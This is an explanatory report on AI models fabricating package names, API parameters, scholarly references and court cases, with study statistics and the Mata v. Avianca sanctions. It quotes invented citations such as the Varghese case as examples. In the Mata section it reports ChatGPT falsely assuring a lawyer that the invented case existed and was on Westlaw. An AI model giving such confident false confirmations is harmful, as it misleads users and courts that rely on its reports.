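A model can also accept an invented package name from the user. Dasu and colleagues gave 17 open-weight models 270 impossible requests, including some that named packages the researchers had made up. A typical request of this kind asked the model to use a particular npm package to make a web server faster.

The models wrote code or instructions as if the invented item existed in 94% of cases for npm packages and 87% for packages in the programming language Rust. The rates were 76% for C header files, 63% for both Python packages and Go modules, and 33% for Java APIs. DeepSeek V3.2 accepted all 22 of the invented npm and Rust names. When Churilov tested the same model by having it choose packages itself, fewer than 5% of the names were invented.

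The two rates aren't comparable, because accepting a false name is a different failure from producing one. When Spracklen and colleagues asked four older models whether a name was a valid Python package, three were right more than 75% of the time. Most models in *PhantomBench* also did comparatively well when asked directly whether something existed.

Models handled misspellings much better. When a request contained a misspelled version of a real package name, they usually corrected it, and only 14% of answers treated the misspelling as real. Unlike a well-formed invented name, a misspelling corresponds to a real name that the model has learned and can use to correct it.

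Larger models did only slightly better. The smallest models, with up to 7 billion parameters, accepted every invented npm and Rust name, and the largest, with at least 80 billion, accepted 85% of them. MiniMax-M3 did best overall in the study, but it described a nonexistent package to a user as an HTML-cleaning library from Microsoft and explained its options. Such details give users less reason to check the registry.

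The percentages for individual languages are based on few requests, only 12 for npm and 10 for Rust. Raj and Sahu found a similar effect in models that run on a user's own computer, which invented names in 0–10% of routine coding tasks but in 40–73% of prompts written to provoke inventions.

### Invented endpoints and parameters

Models also invent calls that real APIs don't support. *Benchmarking Web API Integration Code Generation* (Maninger, Chemnitz and colleagues, 2025) tested this for web APIs, which programs use by sending requests over the internet. Each request goes to an endpoint, which is an address combined with a method such as GET or POST, and usually includes named parameters.

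To create a calendar in Google Calendar, for example, a program puts the calendar's title in a parameter called `summary`. Many other services would call this parameter `title` or `name`, so a model that relied on the usual convention would use the wrong name.

Maninger and colleagues used Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to create 395 tasks from the technical specifications of four services (Asana, Google Calendar, Google Sheets and Slack), one for each endpoint. They checked them all by hand and corrected the faulty ones. The tested models had to complete JavaScript code without seeing the documentation. For open models, 14–39% of the addresses in runnable code didn't exist in the service's specification, compared with 9% for OpenAI's GPT-4o. When the researchers supplied the correct endpoint, 6–31% of the open models' parameters were not allowed for that endpoint, compared with 5% for GPT-4o.

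Most of these models date from 2023 and 2024, and current models may have lower rates. Developers can reduce such errors by giving a model the relevant documentation, which researchers have tested on CloudAPIBench and other benchmarks.

The models did better on HTTP methods, and most chose the right one more than 80% of the time. Only a few methods exist, and GET and POST are by far the most common, so even a guess is often right. There are far more possible addresses and parameter names, as there are with package names.

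GPT-4o gave the correct address 78% of the time, a nonexistent one 9% of the time, and a real one that didn't match the task 13% of the time. *Identifying and Mitigating API Misuse in Large Language Models* (Zhuo, He and colleagues, 2025) likewise distinguishes software library methods and parameters that don't exist from real methods that do the wrong job.

Most invented endpoints fail when the program runs, because the service returns an error. An invented parameter can be harder to notice, because some services ignore parameters they don't recognise. The request can then appear to succeed without doing everything the developer wanted.

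### Invented functions in Python libraries

Miranda-Pena, Reeson and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of Static Analysis Methods*, looked for invented functions, parameters and imports in Python code. Depending on the model and the benchmark, 5.4–22.2% of answers from three small open models contained at least one. For example, one model gave a real word-counting tool a parameter it does not have, `punctuation_pattern`.

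The researchers identified inventions by the type of error the code produced, a method that also catches other mistakes. They checked a sample of the failures by hand and found that on two of the three benchmarks, more than 30% of the apparent inventions came from unclear tasks. For example, a prompt might call for code to process a "dataset" without specifying which of two common data formats the test would use, so the model's code could be reasonable and still fail.

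Results also depend on whether researchers count invented elements or affected calls. *A Systematic Literature Review of Code Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes both measures. If a model writes ten API calls and one contains five invented parameters, the average is 0.5 inventions per call, but only 10% of the calls are affected. The average is more useful for estimating how much a developer has to correct, and the percentage for estimating how often code will fail.

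Using another model to find the inventions is not very reliable. *Synthetic Hallucinations, Real Gains* (2026) describes a test in which three small OpenAI models judged about 100,000 pieces of code containing deliberate inventions. The judges missed invented imports 93% of the time on average, compared with about 75% for the other types of invention. This may be because an import statement contains little besides the package's name, so a judge that doesn't recognize the package can only assess the form of the name.

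Model judges also reject correct code. In one set from *Hallucination Inspector* (2026), a study of code migration between API versions, half of the items that a judge flagged as invented were valid API calls, and the judge missed eight invented ones. A method that looked up each name instead of estimating its plausibility produced no false alarms.

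## How false scholarly references are put together

A model can write a complete scholarly reference when it remembers only some of the details, or none.

### Which parts follow conventions

The table shows what a model can supply from general patterns and what it must have memorized about the particular paper. A DOI (digital object identifier) is a permanent code for an article.

| Part | What general patterns supply | What the model has to remember |
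|---|---|---|
| Authors | Surnames and initials common in the field | Who wrote the paper |
| Title | Topic words and stock phrases such as "a review" | The exact wording |
| Venue | A few likely journals or conferences | Which one published the paper |
| Year | A plausible period for the topic | The exact year |
| Volume | A number that usually rises with the year | The volume, if the year or venue is uncertain |
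| Pages | Two numbers, the second one larger | Both numbers |
| DOI | The opening "10." and a slash | Most of the remaining characters |

Some parts of a reference also constrain each other. The proceedings of NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, reached volume 33 in 2020 and volume 34 in 2021, so anyone who knows the year can work out the volume. In Niimi's study of GPT-4.1, the model wrongly placed a 2022 journal article in the 2023 NeurIPS proceedings but gave the correct volume for that year, 36. A volume that matches the year is therefore weak evidence that a reference is right.

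Citation style seems to make little difference to how often models get references wrong. *Where Fake Citations Are Made* (Chen, Quan and colleagues, 2026) collected about 108,000 references on 50 computer science topics from nine open-weight models, using eight styles such as APA and IEEE. For every part of the reference, error rates differed by less than four percentage points between any two styles. That would be expected if models know the formats well but get the contents wrong.

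### The RFM example

The nonexistent RFM paper from the start of this report combines real and made-up parts:

- **Authors.** Ravindra Chitturi and Rajagopal Raghunathan wrote a real 2007 article with a third author. GPT-4.1 used their surnames with the wrong initials and added two more authors, Sciandra and Sikora, for whom Niimi gives no source.
- **Title.** A real 2005 article by Fader, Hardie and Lee is called "RFM and CLV: Using Iso-Value Curves for Customer Base Analysis". (CLV stands for customer lifetime value.) The false title has the same first four words and then continues "Customer Data for Improved Decision Making".
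- **Journal.** The *Journal of Direct, Data and Digital Marketing Practice* exists, but both real articles appeared in the *Journal of Marketing Research*.
- **Numbers.** The year, volume, issue and pages (2010, volume 12, issue 1, pages 1–10) belong to no known paper on the subject.

The numbers are made up but not random. An earlier version of the study, *Hallucinations in Bibliographic Recommendation* (2025), cites a real article from issue 9(3) of the journal, published in 2008, and the later version cites one from issue 14(4), published in 2013. If the journal had four issues a year, issue 12(1) would have appeared between mid-2010 and early 2011, which fits the false date. Pages 1–10 also suit the first article in a volume.

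Niimi concludes that the model merged several real entries. The overlaps make this likely but don't prove it, because "RFM" and "CLV" are standard terms that a model could combine without drawing on the 2005 article.

### What GPT-4.1 remembered

Niimi asked GPT-4.1 for five recent papers on each of 20 computer science topics and checked the 100 references in Google Scholar. Of these, 15 were correct, 68 were partly wrong and 17 were invented. The model did best on vision transformers and diffusion models and worst on graph transformers and LoRA, a method for adapting large models with limited computing resources. These rankings are rough because each topic had only five references.

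Niimi used citation counts as a stand-in for how often a paper appears in the training data. References scored 2 if correct, 1 if partly wrong and 0 if invented. The average was 1.245 in the more cited half and 0.725 in the less cited half. This comparison exaggerates the effect of citation count, because invented papers have no citations and presumably fell into the lower half. If all 17 invented papers did, the real papers in that half averaged about 1.1.

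The analysis of existing papers alone is better evidence. A program converted each generated reference and its genuine counterpart into lists of numbers and measured their similarity, with 1 meaning a near-perfect match. The correlation between similarity and the logarithm of the citation count was 0.75. (Niimi used 81 references here, although 83 matched real papers, and doesn't explain the difference.) The fitted line was

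similarity = 0.129 + 0.088 × ln(citations).

It predicts a similarity of about 0.53 for a paper with 100 citations, 0.74 for one with 1,000 and 0.94 for one with 10,000. A reference with several errors can still score fairly high. The faulty reference to the Mega paper, for example, scored 0.798.

Niimi also identified two turning points. The first comes from fitting an S-shaped curve to the similarity scores, rescaled so that the lowest in the sample is 0 and the highest is 1. The curve reaches its midpoint where

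ln(citations) = 2.360/0.523 ≈ 4.51,

or about 90 citations. Niimi interprets this as the point where the model begins to shift from composing references to recalling them.

The second, at about 1,200 citations, comes from a cluster of highly cited papers with scores near 1, rather than from the curve, which is only about 80% of the way up at that point. Niimi took the least cited paper in that cluster, which had 1,248 citations. GPT-4.1 recalled the details of many papers above this level almost perfectly, including one with 12 authors, but not all. It got the journal, year, volume and pages wrong for the original paper on retrieval-augmented generation, which had over 12,000 citations. The figure is better read as the level at which near-perfect recall becomes possible than as a guarantee of it.

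Models can also mix up famous papers with similar titles. Ian Goodfellow and colleagues published "Generative adversarial nets" in 2014 and "Generative adversarial networks" in 2020. GPT-4.1 credited them with "Generative Adversarial Nets: A Review and New Perspectives", which matches neither title. Niimi counts this reference as partly wrong rather than invented, but a search for the title would find no such paper, so the figure of 17 inventions may be slightly low.

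The study covers one model, one discipline and 100 references. Its citation counts date from October 2025, more than a year after the model's training data ended, so they overstate how often newer papers could have appeared in that data. Larger studies support the link between citation count and recall, but not the turning points. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) describes an analysis of 274,000 references that GPT-4o generated for papers in many disciplines. Only 40–50% existed, and about 90% of those were among the most cited tenth of papers in their field.

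### Which parts the model learns first

For the 68 partly wrong references, Niimi measured how strongly the accuracy of each part correlated with the paper's citation count. The correlations were 0.60 for titles, 0.57 for co-authors, 0.50 for first authors, 0.37 for journals, 0.31 for pages, 0.25 for volumes and 0.04 for years. Titles and first authors became steadily more accurate as citations increased, even at low counts, while co-authors and journals were almost always wrong below about 1,000 citations. Volumes and pages remained unreliable even for highly cited papers. Niimi's explanation is that web pages and discussions often mention a paper's title and first author, but seldom its page numbers.

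Niimi also concludes that the model hardly learns years and instead guesses a plausible period for the topic. A simpler explanation is that Niimi's prompt requested "recent" papers and used 2023 as the example year in the required format. In Niimi's four detailed examples of errors, all involving well-known papers, GPT-4.1 gave the year as 2023, although the papers came out between 2020 and 2022. The analysis also left out the 15 fully correct references, all of which had the right year.

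Years weren't unusually difficult for models in other studies. In Chen and colleagues' data, most models got years right about as often as titles. When the researchers asked for 15 references at a time, author lists were the least accurate part for every model, with 3–13% correct.

By contrast, Linardon and colleagues found the lowest error rate in author lists (14.9%) and the highest in DOIs (36.2%) in their 2025 study of GPT-4o, *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*. The results differ partly because Linardon and colleagues counted errors only in references to real papers, while Chen and colleagues also included invented papers, whose author lists can't be correct.

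Chen and colleagues also examined whether the parts of a reference fail for a common reason inside the model. They trained probes on the activations of Qwen2.5-32B, each one to detect errors in a single part. The probes worked well on their own part (AUROC 0.81 to 0.92) but were close to chance on the others (0.46 to 0.59). When the researchers switched off 224 neurons linked to title errors, title accuracy rose from 76.3% to 82.8%, a gain of only six or seven titles because the test used about 100 references. Switching off the neurons linked to author errors made author names more accurate but titles less accurate.

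These results suggest that the model has no single internal signal for a false reference.

### Walters and Wilder's test of ChatGPT

The best-known early figures come from Walters and Wilder (2023), in *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT*. In April 2023, they had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write short papers on 42 topics, such as the purpose of Stonehenge and the effects of Brexit, and searched for all 636 works cited. GPT-3.5 had invented 55% of its references and GPT-4 18%. Among the references to real works, 43% of GPT-3.5's and 24% of GPT-4's contained a substantive error, most often a wrong number.

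Only 2% of the invented articles named a journal that doesn't exist. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each invented 70% of the book chapters they cited, compared with 23% of books for GPT-3.5 and 8% for GPT-4. A chapter reference needs both a chapter title and a book title, and in over half of GPT-3.5's invented chapters, the book was invented too.

Every reference followed APA style overall, although about 40% had small formatting mistakes, mainly in capitalisation. Invented and real references had the same kinds of mistakes, so untidy formatting did not help tell them apart.

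### Why published rates differ so much

Published rates of invented references range from below 20% to over 90%. Some of the extremes come from very small samples. Walters and Wilder list an early geography study that found a rate of 94% in a sample of 18 references. But rates also differ between large studies, for four main reasons.

In *GhostCite*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models from 2024 and 2025 the same requests in 40 fields of computer science. With web search off, the rate of untraceable references varied by model: 15% for DeepSeek V3.1, 21% for Claude Sonnet 4, 43% for GPT-5, 60% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 95% for Tencent's Hunyuan-A13B.

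The rate of fabricated references varies by topic. In the same study, it averaged 29% across all models for computational linguistics and 80% for digital libraries. In Linardon and colleagues' study, GPT-4o's rate was 6% for major depression but 28–29% for less familiar disorders.

Naser asked ten models for either "recent and influential" or "seminal and foundational" references. Every model produced a higher rate of false references when asked for recent work. Across the models, the rate was 74% for recent references and 55% for foundational ones. Both figures are above the study's overall rate of 42%, so they probably cover only part of the data. Recent papers have had less time to accumulate mentions, and some appeared after the model's training ended.

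Naser scored each reference from 0 to 100 by comparing its title, authors and year with real records, and counted anything below 80 as hallucinated. Lowering the cutoff to 65 reduces the overall hallucination rate from 42% to 17%. The lower figure is probably closer to the share of references that were invented, because 71 of the 75 references checked with scores between 65 and 79 were real.

Naser classed only 6% of the hallucinated references as outright fabrications, meaning they resembled no indexed paper. Some of the other 94% may also have been invented, because bibliographic databases are so large that a made-up title containing common topic words will often resemble a real one by chance. A reference like the RFM example could easily be counted as a corrupted version of a real paper.

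### Newer models without search

*Distortion Instead of Hallucination* (Niimi, 2026) is the most useful test of newer models working from memory. It covers GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, both from late 2025. Niimi asked each model for ten famous peer-reviewed journal articles on each of 25 computer science topics, once with little or no reasoning and once with more, which gave 250 references per setting.

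| Model and setting | Correct | Partly wrong | Invented |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, no reasoning | 140 | 90 | 20 (8.0%) |
| GPT-5.2, medium reasoning | 166 | 57 | 27 (10.8%) |
| Gemini 3 Flash, minimal reasoning | 158 | 77 | 15 (6.0%) |
| Gemini 3 Flash, high reasoning | 123 | 97 | 30 (12.0%) |

These rates are well below the 17% for GPT-4.1, but the new prompt asked for famous papers instead of recent ones, which makes the task easier. Topaz and colleagues reported a rate of 35.3% for 2026 models on a harder task, supplying the missing reference for a specific passage. The two studies suggest that newer models seldom invent references when a user wants well-known papers on a popular topic, but still often do when the request is narrow.

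In *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5*, the model invented 195 of 2,736 references on orthopaedic guidelines (7.1%), and fewer than half of all the references were fully correct. The researchers tested the default version of ChatGPT, which can search the web, so the 7.1% rate doesn't measure the model's memory alone.

The invented references in Niimi's newer study show the influence of title conventions. Of the 57 that the models produced with more reasoning, 25 were presented as surveys or reviews. One was "Privacy-preserving knowledge distillation: A review and outlook", supposedly in *IEEE Access*, a journal that covers many subjects. Adding "a review" to almost any topic gives a believable title, and a broad journal could plausibly have published it.

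### Does asking for a fixed number cause the inventions?

Most of these studies required a set number of references. Xu and colleagues asked for exactly 10, 20 or 30 and did not allow an empty list. Niimi asked for a fixed number with no added explanation, and acknowledges that this effectively ruled out "I don't know". A model might therefore invent papers only to fill the quota, even if it can detect the limits of its knowledge.

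GPT-4.1 could leave uncertain fields blank, but it could not omit a paper. One invented reference, "Self-Attention for Raw Numerical Tabular Data", has four authors, a year and a journal but no volume or page numbers.

Chen and colleagues asked models for 5, 10 or 15 references to test the effect of list length. For Qwen3-30B-Instruct, the share of correct titles fell from 55.2% to 43.1% and then 34.4%. The average number of correct titles per list rose from 2.8 to 4.3 and then 5.2, so each additional five references added fewer correct titles. Across models, the first two references in a list were the most accurate. Asking for more references evidently pushes models beyond the papers they have memorized best.

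However, about 45% of the titles were wrong even when the model had to name only five papers. Xu and colleagues also found no consistent difference between requests for 10, 20 and 30 references.

Models also invent references when the prompt doesn't require a fixed number. The RFM prompt asked for "recent academic papers" without specifying how many. Walters and Wilder asked for at least five sources. GPT-4 gave an average of 9.9, well above the minimum, and invented 18% of them. GPT-3.5 gave fewer than five in 29% of its papers, so it could evidently fall short of the request, yet it still invented more than half of the references it gave.

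Asking for a fixed number of references can't easily explain which ones the model gets wrong either. Niimi asked for five papers on every topic, but accuracy still varied with citation counts, a pattern that gaps in the model's memory explain much better.

Ten models gave no formal references, real or false, in 3,030 answers to questions that didn't ask for any. Naser takes this as evidence for the opposite view, that prompts cause the problem. But it shows only that models need to be asked for references before they give them, not that asking makes the references false.

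Strict requirements in a prompt can cause a different error, in which the model changes details it has probably memorized. In Niimi's newer study, many of the best-known papers on the chosen topics had appeared at conferences, but the prompt allowed only journal articles. GPT-5.2 broke this rule in 75% of its references without reasoning and in 13% with reasoning. However, the share of real papers that it falsely presented as journal articles rose from 4.8% without reasoning to 10.8% with it. In one example, a well-known NeurIPS paper on forecasting was cited as an article in an IEEE journal, with a made-up volume, issue and page range.

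The number of papers requested therefore affects how often a model has to go beyond what it has memorized, but it doesn't cause the gaps in what was memorized. None of these experiments measured how many invented papers would remain if the model could return a shorter list. To find out, researchers could give the same model the same topics twice, first requiring ten papers and then asking for up to ten that it is confident exist, and compare how many invented papers are avoided and how many real ones are lost.

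## Invented court cases

American lawyers cite court decisions in a short, rigid format, which makes a false citation easy to compose. The best-known example comes from a document that lawyers filed in a New York federal court in March 2023:

Varghese v. China Southern Airlines Co., Ltd., 925 F.3d 1339 (11th Cir. 2019)

No court ever decided this case, but every part of the citation has the right form.

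### The parts of a case citation

| Part | In this example | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Parties | Varghese v. China Southern Airlines Co., Ltd. | The two sides in the dispute |
| Volume | 925 | The volume that contains the decision |
| Reporter | F.3d | The third series of the *Federal Reporter*, which prints decisions of the federal appeals courts |
| Page | 1339 | The page on which the decision begins |
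| Court | 11th Cir. | The federal appeals court for Alabama, Florida and Georgia |
| Year | 2019 | The year of the decision |

To cite a particular passage, lawyers add a second page number, called a pincite. Decisions that appear only in a commercial database are identified by a number in that database instead, such as 2025 WL 574234 on Westlaw.

Some parts of a case citation limit the others. Case reporters print decisions roughly in order of date, so the volume largely determines the year, and a citation to the *Federal Reporter* rules out state courts. A model can learn both patterns from the many citations in its training data. The names of the parties have hardly any such limits. In a suit against an airline, for example, the plaintiff could have almost any name.

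A false citation can also lead to a real page. Page 1339 of volume 925 exists, but it is part of J.D. v. Azar, which begins on page 1291 and was decided by a different appeals court. So anyone checking a citation has to compare the case names as well as look up the page.

### Mata v. Avianca

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, saying a metal serving cart had struck his knee during a flight. Avianca replied that he had sued too late under the Montreal Convention, a treaty with a two-year time limit. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, wanted to argue that an airline's bankruptcy pauses this limit. His firm's research service gave him little access to federal cases, so he used ChatGPT.

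According to Judge Kevin Castel's *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (2023), Schwartz first asked ChatGPT to argue the point, and it did so without citing any cases. He then entered requests such as "provide case law in support" and "show me more cases", which presupposed that such cases existed. ChatGPT supplied them, and six of the decisions the lawyers later submitted to the court were invented. All six names pair a surname with an airline, as in Shaboon v. Egyptair and Miller v. United Airlines.

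The text of the Varghese decision cited further cases that don't exist. The table compares eight of ChatGPT's false citations with the real decisions that Castel found at the same place in the reporters. (B.R. is the *Bankruptcy Reporter*, and F. Supp. 2d prints decisions of federal trial courts.)

| Name in the false citation | Place | Court and year given | Court and year of the real decision there |
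|---|---|---|---|
| Varghese | 925 F.3d 1339 | 11th Cir. 2019 | D.C. Cir. 2019 |
| Miller | 174 F.3d 366 | 2d Cir. 1999 | 3d Cir. 1999 |
| Petersen | 905 F. Supp. 2d 121 | D.D.C. 2012 | D.D.C. 2012 |
| Holliday | 738 F.2d 1153 | 11th Cir. 1984 | 11th Cir. 1984 |
| General Wire Spring | 556 F.2d 713 | 5th Cir. 1977 | 4th Cir. 1977 |
| Zaunbrecher | 772 F.3d 1278 | 11th Cir. 2014 | 11th Cir. 2014 |
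| Zicherman | 516 F.3d 1237 | 11th Cir. 2008 | 11th Cir. 2008 |
| BDC 56 | 330 B.R. 466 | Bankr. D.N.H. 2005 | Bankr. S.D.N.Y. 2005 |

The year fits the volume in all eight citations, and the court is right in four. The Petersen and Holliday citations each give the first page of a real decision, so the model may have reproduced a real citation and attached the wrong name to it.

The last two rows look like blends of real citations. Zicherman v. Korean Air Lines is a real Supreme Court decision at 516 U.S. 217, and In re BDC 56 is a real appeals court decision at 330 F.3d 111. For both, ChatGPT kept the name and volume number but changed the reporter and gave a year that suited the new one. A search by name would find the real decisions, so these two are closer to corrupted citations than to pure inventions.

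Other details of the Varghese decision were just as conventional. Its docket number, 18-13694, fits an appeal filed in 2018, but it belongs to a real case, Cornea v. U.S. Attorney General. The three judges named on the decision are also real. Castel noted that one of them, Patrick Higginbotham, sits on the Fifth Circuit, but this would have been weak evidence that the decision was fake, because he sometimes sits on the Eleventh Circuit as a visiting judge, as Elrod (2026) points out in *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions*.

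The decision's text was much less convincing than its citation. It starts with a claim over the death of George Scaria Varghese but then describes Anish Varghese, a passenger whom the airline had denied boarding on a flight from Bangkok. His bankruptcy falls under Chapter 7 in one place and Chapter 13 in another, and the decision breaks off without a conclusion. Castel called its legal analysis "gibberish". Newer models write more coherently, so readers can no longer count on such errors to spot an invented case.

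Schwartz also asked ChatGPT whether Varghese was a real case. It replied that the case "does indeed exist" and was available on Westlaw and LexisNexis, the two main legal databases.

That was almost true for a few days, because Castel attached the false decision to his opinion as an appendix, and both databases initially included its full text, with links for its citations, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). They soon replaced the text with an image and now put warnings on decisions that discuss false citations.

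### Invented cases, false quotations and misdescribed cases

Most public discussion groups several different errors together. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, distinguish five:

- a citation that matches no real case
- a case name and a reporter citation that belong to two different real cases
- a pincite to the wrong page
- a quotation that doesn't appear in the cited case
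- a real case that doesn't support the point for which the lawyer cites it.

Only the first is clearly an invented case. Varghese also counts as one because no case of that name exists, even though its volume and page number lead to a real decision.

A single filing often contains several of these errors. In *Fletcher*, a Fifth Circuit appeal, the court listed 16 fabricated quotations and five other serious misstatements in a brief that a lawyer had drafted with AI. The brief cited court decisions for 15 of the quotations, and cited the same Supreme Court case, *Fox v. Vice*, for four of them. Chief Judge Elrod wrote that the problem now often involves false quotations or statements of law attributed to real cases, and that these are harder to recognise than fake cases.

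Invented cases were still the most common error in early 2026, at least among those that courts described. *AI Hallucination Cases*, a database kept by the French lawyer and lecturer Damien Charlotin, labels each entry by type of error. Of 50 entries dated 13 to 26 January 2026, 47 include fabricated case law, and the other three contain only false quotations or other errors. The high share may partly reflect what courts notice, because nonexistent cases are easier to detect than misdescribed ones.

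### Tests of models without a legal database

*Large Legal Fictions* (Dahl, Magesh and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known early measurements. The researchers asked models specific questions about randomly chosen federal cases, such as what a case had decided. The error rate ranged from 58% for GPT-4 to 88% for Llama 2. Models erred more on trial court decisions than on Supreme Court decisions, and more on obscure cases than on prominent ones, much as GPT-4.1 recalled highly cited papers best. The models also often failed to correct false premises in a question.

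These figures don't show how often models invent cases, because the questions were about real ones.

For questions about a case's main holding (the legal rule it established), Dahl and colleagues looked for contradictions between two answers from the same model. This method misses errors that a model repeats. Liu and colleagues later checked 300 of the answers by hand and found 42 without a hallucination.

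Liu and colleagues also ran a newer test that comes closer to measuring invention. They gave eight ChatGPT models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1, the same 92 requests to draft legal documents like those in which courts had found false citations. They checked more than 8,000 citations in Westlaw and CourtListener, a free collection of court decisions. They counted a citation as hallucinated if it matched no real case or if the case name didn't match the reporter citation.

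The rate fell from about 25% for GPT-3.5 models to 1.23% for the best version of GPT-4o, from mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1. The researchers conclude that newer models are no longer consistently better. The newest model they tested dates from late 2025, so the test can't show whether models released in 2026 have improved.

These rates are much lower than those Dahl and colleagues found, partly because a model drafting a document can choose cases it remembers well. GPT-3.5 did this most. Half of the cases it cited had more than 500 citations in other decisions, compared with a median of 105 for one GPT-4o version.

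Newer models also cite more cases per document, so a low rate can still affect many documents. If a brief contained 20 citations and errors were independent, the chance of at least one false citation would be

1 − (1 − 0.0123)²⁰ ≈ 22%

at GPT-4o's best rate, and about 74% at GPT-5.1's. The real figures are probably lower, because errors tend to cluster in the same documents.

### What Charlotin's database counts

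Charlotin's page listed 1,455 cases on 17 May 2026. Robert (2026) reports in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* that the total had reached 2,334 by 23 November.

Charlotin's database covers decisions in which a court or tribunal found, or at least implied, that a party had relied on material invented by AI. An opponent's allegation isn't enough, although the database includes some judicial decisions in which someone alleged the use of AI but nobody confirmed it.

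One decision may discuss a dozen invented cases and another only a false quotation, so the total doesn't show how many cases were invented. It isn't an error rate either, because nobody knows how many filings used AI without a problem. It also leaves out every false citation that nobody noticed or that the court didn't mention in writing. Charlotin told Robert that he doesn't think there are "that many cases, all things considered".

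Other trackers use different rules. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) lists 100 UK entries but includes suspected and disputed incidents. By 5 June 2026, Westlaw had put its warning on 797 American decisions and Lexis had put its own on 889. Charlotin listed 1,058 American cases at the start of that month.

### The Canadian count

In *Fictitious case law a systemic problem in Canadian courts*, Macintosh Zheng (2026) searched published Canadian decisions for phrases judges use when they can't verify a citation. Between 1 January 2024 and 10 March 2026, courts and tribunals identified at least 211 nonexistent cases in 111 decisions. Seven of the decisions came from 2024, 80 from 2025 and 24 from the first ten weeks of 2026, a pace of about 125 a year.

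In 54 of the 111 decisions, the court didn't say which citations were false, so the real number of invented cases is probably well above 211. Courts found or presumed that AI was responsible in only 82 decisions, so some of the false citations in the other 29 may not have come from AI. Macintosh Zheng and Charlotin are each developing a tool for checking citations, so both have a commercial interest in the problem, but anyone can read the published decisions they rely on.

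### Who files invented cases

People without a lawyer account for most of the recorded incidents. They filed the false citations in 87 of the 111 Canadian decisions (78%), and Lee attributes 64% of the British entries to them. In the United States, the share was about 60% in June 2026.

Pfefferkorn's Stanford study, *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, examines the lawyers behind the filings in 114 American cases from Charlotin's database, decided between June 2023 and October 2025. Of the 129 firms and government offices involved, half were solo practices and another 40% were firms with 2 to 25 lawyers. Plaintiffs' lawyers were responsible in 56% of the cases and defendants' lawyers in 31%.

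Only 34 of the 114 decisions named the AI tool. Eighteen of these involved ChatGPT, six involved Westlaw's AI tools and three involved LexisNexis's. Specialist tools that search a legal database can therefore also contribute to false filings.

The study didn't measure how many filings small firms make or how many lawyers use each tool, so these shares don't show that small firms are more careless or that ChatGPT is less accurate than its competitors. A small firm may also have nobody available to check a brief, and it may have limited access to legal databases, as Schwartz's firm did.

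### How opponents and judges find them

Opposing lawyers have a strong reason to look up the cases cited against their client. In Mata, Avianca's lawyers told the court two weeks after the filing that they couldn't find most of the cases, and listed seven. Castel's search also failed, so he ordered Mata's lawyers to produce copies. They submitted excerpts that ChatGPT had generated. The clerk of the Eleventh Circuit then confirmed that the court had not decided Varghese and that nobody of that name had been a party there since at least 2010.

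Judges sometimes discover invented cases themselves. A magistrate judge in New York found that five cases cited in one motion didn't exist, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). He complained that he had to research lawyers' misuse of AI instead of settling a routine procedural question.

An invented case is more likely to escape notice when neither side has a lawyer, or when the error comes from the judge. Charlotin's January entries include an Indian case in which a judge cited four fabricated decisions.

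### Sanctions

Courts usually respond mildly. Of the 50 January entries in Charlotin's database, 18 record a warning and only four record a fine or an order to pay costs. Some courts also strike out the filing, report the lawyer to the bar or require extra training.

In American federal courts, Rule 11 requires lawyers to make a reasonable inquiry before they file a legal argument. If an opponent asks for sanctions, the lawyer has 21 days to withdraw the filing before the court can penalise objectively unreasonable conduct. A judge who considers sanctions without such a request, as Castel did, must find bad faith before imposing them.

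Castel found that both lawyers had acted in bad faith. Schwartz had searched for Varghese without success and didn't tell the court. His colleague Peter LoDuca had signed the filing without reading any of the cases in it. Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 jointly and ordered them to write to their client and to each judge whom ChatGPT had falsely named as the author of a decision. He wrote that the record would have looked "quite different" if they had admitted the problem early.

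Later courts have also punished evasiveness. The lawyer in *Fletcher* had to pay $2,500 after giving the court explanations it didn't believe. A court in Oregon fined a lawyer $15,500, partly for a lack of candour. In a New York appeal described in the New York State Bar Association's *Beyond the Mirage*, a lawyer cited more false cases after the other side had exposed the first six. The court imposed a $5,000 sanction for the false cases, which totalled 23.

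The largest sums are often for the other side's legal costs. In Illinois, a firm and one of its partners had to pay $59,500 to the lawyers who discovered their false citations. But courts' responses vary widely. UIC Law Library's *Oozing Into the Courts* describes a Seventh Circuit appeal in which the majority only reminded the lawyer to take care, although a dissenting judge wanted sanctions.

### Why the recorded number rises and falls

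The number of recorded decisions is the product of four things:

recorded decisions = false filings × share detected × share discussed in a decision × share the database finds.

The number of false filings depends on how many people use AI, how often it invents cases and how many users check the result. If the rate of invention halved while use tripled, their number would rise by half. Publicity after Mata probably also raised the share detected, since lawyers and judges now know what to look for. The growth from 2023 to 2025 could therefore come from more use, more detection or both, and it doesn't show that models became less accurate.

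The same uncertainty applies to the recent decline. Robert reports 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth up to 23 November. Charlotin attributes the decline largely to better models and tools.

Part of the decline may be due to a delay in recording cases. The database had about 712 cases in late December 2025. By October 2026, it had 2,203, of which 1,264 were from 2026, according to *Commit or Abstain?* (2026). The other 939 were from earlier years, so more than 200 of them were added after 2025 ended. If later additions raised the third-quarter figure by 23%, it would match the current first-quarter figure.

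A better measure would be the share of false citations in a random sample of court filings, checked in the same way every year. It would include errors that opponents and judges had missed, and it wouldn't depend on how many decisions courts publish.

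## Retrieval and checks that a named thing exists

Looking up a name in a registry can catch an invented name even when the model states it with complete confidence, because the result doesn't depend on the model's memory. Developers can use lookups to give the model real documents before it answers, to correct a draft, or to block names missing from the registry.

### Three remedies for the same request

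When asked for papers on RFM analysis, GPT-4.1 cited "RFM and CLV: Using Customer Data for Improved Decision Making", which does not exist. Each remedy would handle that request differently.

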